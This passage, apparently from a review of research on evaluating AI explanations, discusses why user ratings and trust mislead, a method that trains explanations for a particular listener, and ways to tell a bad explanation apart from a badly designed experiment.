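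Ratings can also favour the wrong explanation. Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments, which a different model had written afterwards, and for 56.5% of the original model's own reasoning. When they found this reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

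Specialists' ratings have the same weakness. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, by Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), 22 doctors diagnosed lung conditions with four formats of explanation. The doctors trusted highlighted text most, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. They were right at least 95% of the time on average and had little room to improve, so this is weak evidence that the format doesn't matter. Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied how data scientists use interpretability tools, and Moshkovitz and colleagues cite that study as showing that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' own survey, about three-quarters of respondents said explanations had helped at least moderately, but only 11.8% had evaluated them with a user study.

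Trust is also a flawed measure because more of it isn't always better. Suppose a model makes 100 recommendations and 20 are wrong. A loan officer who follows all 100 will probably report more trust than one who follows only the 80 correct ones, though the second officer makes better decisions. The lender needs to know how often officers follow correct recommendations and how often they follow wrong ones.

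Ratings are poor evidence that people understand an explanation. In one case, human-resources managers' ratings rose while their test scores fell. In another, online workers thought a robot was intelligent because they couldn't understand its numbers. Ratings are still useful for measuring whether people like an explanation, since people may not use software they dislike.

### Explanations trained for a particular listener

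If people need different explanations, developers could train a program to adapt its explanations to its audience. *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication* (Teneggi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for image classifiers. Its explainer describes an image in a few short claims, such as "yellow belly" or "black wing". A listener who can't see the image then guesses what the classifier predicted.

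The method scores each possible explanation roughly like this:

Score = share of claims that are true + α × probability that the listener guesses the prediction

The number α sets how much the listener counts. Teneggi and colleagues mostly used 0.2. Take two explanations that each make six true claims. If the listener has a 10% chance of guessing correctly from one and an 80% chance from the other, they score 1.02 and 1.16. With α at zero they would tie. (The actual formula gives less credit for truthfully stating that a feature is absent.)

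Training alternates between the explainer and the listener. The explainer produces several explanations of each image and learns to prefer the better-scoring one in each pair. The listener, which during training is another neural network, then learns from the new explanations. Because the explainer learns only from these preferences, the method could in principle use the choices of people, whose thinking nobody can model.

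The table shows how often the simulated listeners guessed the classifier's prediction.

| Images | Possible answers | Explainer ignores the listener | Explainer adapts to the listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 | 13.5% | 52.8% |
| Everyday objects | 300 | 33.7% | 67.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 84.6% | 98.7% |

Teneggi and colleagues gave explanations of bird pictures to 40 people, who chose between five species. One version of the explainer had learned to avoid features that most people find hard to judge, such as the shape of the bill or tail. People were more accurate overall with this version, but the results varied by species.

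People identified the American goldfinch correctly 6% of the time when the explainer ignored the listener, 52% when it adapted to a general listener, and 79% when it also avoided difficult features. The 6% is well below the 20% they would get by guessing. In that case, the explainer's claims were true, but they included "black eye" and "solid belly" and never mentioned that the bird was yellow. But for Wilson's warbler, avoiding difficult features reduced accuracy from 60% to 36%, because it left out the bill, which would have helped people identify the bird. Each accuracy figure is based on about 32 answers.

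The simulated listener also predicted some human results poorly. It identified every goldfinch from the general explanations, while people identified about half. This is a good reason to follow a test on simulated listeners with one on people. Teneggi and colleagues also adapted explanations of X-rays to a "doctor" and a "patient", but both were simulated, so nobody knows whether real doctors or patients would understand the adapted explanations better.

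The study tested whether explanations helped listeners work out what the classifier had predicted, which a doctor or loan applicant normally knows already. The explainer could also mention features the classifier hadn't used, as long as they were true of the image and useful to the listener. For example, "yellow belly" may identify a goldfinch even if the classifier relied on the branch behind the bird. The method shows how to suit an explanation to its audience, but an engineer looking for the classifier's mistakes would need claims about the features it used.

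### Did the explanation fail, or the test?

A disappointing result may mean that the explanation was bad, that people didn't know how to use it, or that they didn't need it. Guo and colleagues try to separate these possibilities by comparing people with an ideal reasoner, who makes the best possible use of the available information.

It can be proved that an explanation calculated only from a model's input and output can't help an ideal reasoner who already has both, because it adds no new facts. Such an explanation can help real people only because they don't work out everything that follows from the facts they have.

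Suppose loan officers predict which of 100 applicants will repay. They get 70 right without an explanation and 71 with one, while an ideal reasoner with the full files would get 80 right. To see why the gain is so small, researchers can calculate how many an ideal reasoner would get right using only the officers' original predictions and the explanations. If the result is still about 70, the explanations contained almost no useful information that the officers hadn't already used. If it is 78, the explanations contained useful information that the officers missed, and training or a clearer display might help.

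Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive. Explanations had changed people's accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that most of the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew, so the researchers could have predicted the result before running the experiment. A low figure for added information suggests that an explanation won't help but doesn't prove it, because an explanation with little information of its own can still direct someone to a part of a file they overlooked.

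The method doesn't show whether a different audience would have done better. To find out, researchers have to vary the audience, the task and the explanation, and see which change affects the results.

| Result | Likely reason for the poor performance |
|---|---|
| An ideal reasoner could hardly beat people without the explanation | The task left the explanation nothing to add |
| A human expert's explanation helps, but the program's doesn't | The program's explanation is bad |
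| Engineers improve at a task and applicants don't | The explanation doesn't suit applicants |
| People get better at predicting the model but not at catching its mistakes | The explanation doesn't suit error-catching |
| People improve only after a lesson in reading the explanation | They didn't know how to use it |

Researchers could extend Jabbour and colleagues' experiment by teaching half of the clinicians to read the highlighted images and then asking all of them what the model had relied on. If the trained clinicians recovered most of the lost accuracy, the problem was a lack of training. If they could say that the model had relied on bone density but still followed its advice, clearer explanations probably wouldn't help, and hospitals would need another safeguard.

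The effect of explanations may also change over time. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) identified ten studies that gave people feedback on their performance during the main task. A loan officer who sees which borrowers repay could gradually learn which explanations are warning signs, and researchers would miss this in an experiment without feedback. Practice could also make the officer complacent, so researchers would have to measure the effect over months.

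Defenders of an explanation can always blame a bad result on the audience or the task. To prevent this, researchers should name both before the experiment, as *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* recommends for interpretability research in general, and accept that the explanation failed if it doesn't help that audience with that task. By that standard, the apartment experiments provide little evidence about whether engineers benefit from seeing a model's weights, because the participants were members of the public. Jabbour and colleagues' result is harder to blame on the audience or the task. Regulators had called for explanations to reduce the harm from models' errors, and the study tested this on clinicians, who would have to catch those errors.
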